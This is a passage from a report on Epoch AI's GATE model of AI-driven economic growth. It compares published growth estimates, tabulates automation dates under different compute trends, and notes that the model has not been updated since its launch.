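
Other published estimates vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu is at the low end. According to Potlogea and Ho, he expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years.

| Source | Place and date | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States, over ten years | Less than 0.2 points on top of normal growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | United States, by 2075 | 2.5% |
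| IMF | World, 2027 | 3.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster scenario | United States, by 2040 | Almost 10% |
| GATE, default run | World, 2027 | 23% |
| Bayesian Investor | World, by 2040 | At least 30% |

The table does not rank its rows by accuracy, because some are forecasts and others are scenarios that follow from assumptions. GATE is unusual in how early it puts rapid growth. Others have published growth rates of 10% or 30%, but for 2040. Growth of about 3% in 2026 is compatible with every row except GATE's, so it is evidence against the default run's dates but not evidence for Acemoglu over Bayesian Investor.

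Potlogea and Ho argue for moderate confidence and do not defend those dates. They think it equally mistaken to put the chance of growth above 30% this century below 1% or above 99%. The events of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that position but hardly test it.

### Automation without the investment surge

If investment follows current trends instead of the planner's wishes, GATE's automation formula still gives dates. The table below compares two trends: fivefold yearly growth, as in recent training runs, and 2.6-fold growth, as in total computing capacity. Both start from the largest run at the beginning of 2025. They use Epoch's default compute requirements and assume that software improves at its default pace, slowing as it approaches its limit:

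| Share of tasks AI can do | Training compute grows fivefold a year | Training compute grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, about to rise | 2027 | 2028 |
| 30% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2033 |
| 100% | 2034 | 2039 |

Full automation by about 2040 therefore depends on the compute requirement, which could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but not on the planner's surge in 2025.

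The fivefold path only postpones the surge. If chips improve at Epoch's default pace, the final training run on that path, in 2034, would need about $26 trillion of chips, as much as the planner spends on AI in 2025. The final run on the 2.6-fold path, in 2039, would need about $2.5 trillion of chips, which the world could afford with ordinary growth. Neither figure includes adjustment costs or the chips needed to run AI after training.

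A slow start would affect growth during automation more than it would affect the dates. That growth depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks and how many digital workers there are, and the planner increases both by spending heavily early on. If the same automation took twice as long, the yearly gain from it would be about half as large. The prediction that growth speeds up as fewer human tasks remain follows from the production formula, so it would still hold if automation proceeded at a steady pace.

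The growth rates after full automation depend on the price of effective compute, adjustment costs and the share of output that the economy reinvests, not on the 2025 path. Whether the early failure matters for them depends on its cause. If investors hold back because they doubt that AI can automate the economy, their doubts should fade as automation proceeds, and growth would come later than simulated but otherwise be much the same. If the cause is low saving, or companies capturing little of the value they create, investment could remain below the planner's level indefinitely. If the cause is the cost of robots, growth after full automation would also be lower than simulated, because the model omits that cost throughout.

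### The model since its launch

At launch, Epoch promised a technical paper on GATE's predictions "in the near future" and said it would work on the most important limitations in the coming months. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho published a newsletter article that presents a few runs and their main conclusions but does not vary the parameters systematically. Epoch AI still says in its documentation that it plans to release a sensitivity analysis, which would show how much each parameter affects the results.

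The paper shows signs of haste. Its appendix on solving the model still contains two bracketed notes from one contributor to another. In one, the contributor asks for an explanation of how the program avoids settling on a plan that is only locally best. This matters for the simulated path because a poor solution could also distort the early investment figures.

In its *2025 impact report*, published in January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that it knew of, but said that realistic predictions would require calibrating it with real-world data and fine-tuning its equations and parameters. The report's plans for 2026 include an interactive model that extrapolates trends in revenue and computing power over the next few years, but no new version of GATE. The work on the economics of AI that Epoch lists from late May to early October 2026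 consists mostly of measurements, such as chip supply, prices and the use of AI at work, and includes no update to GATE.
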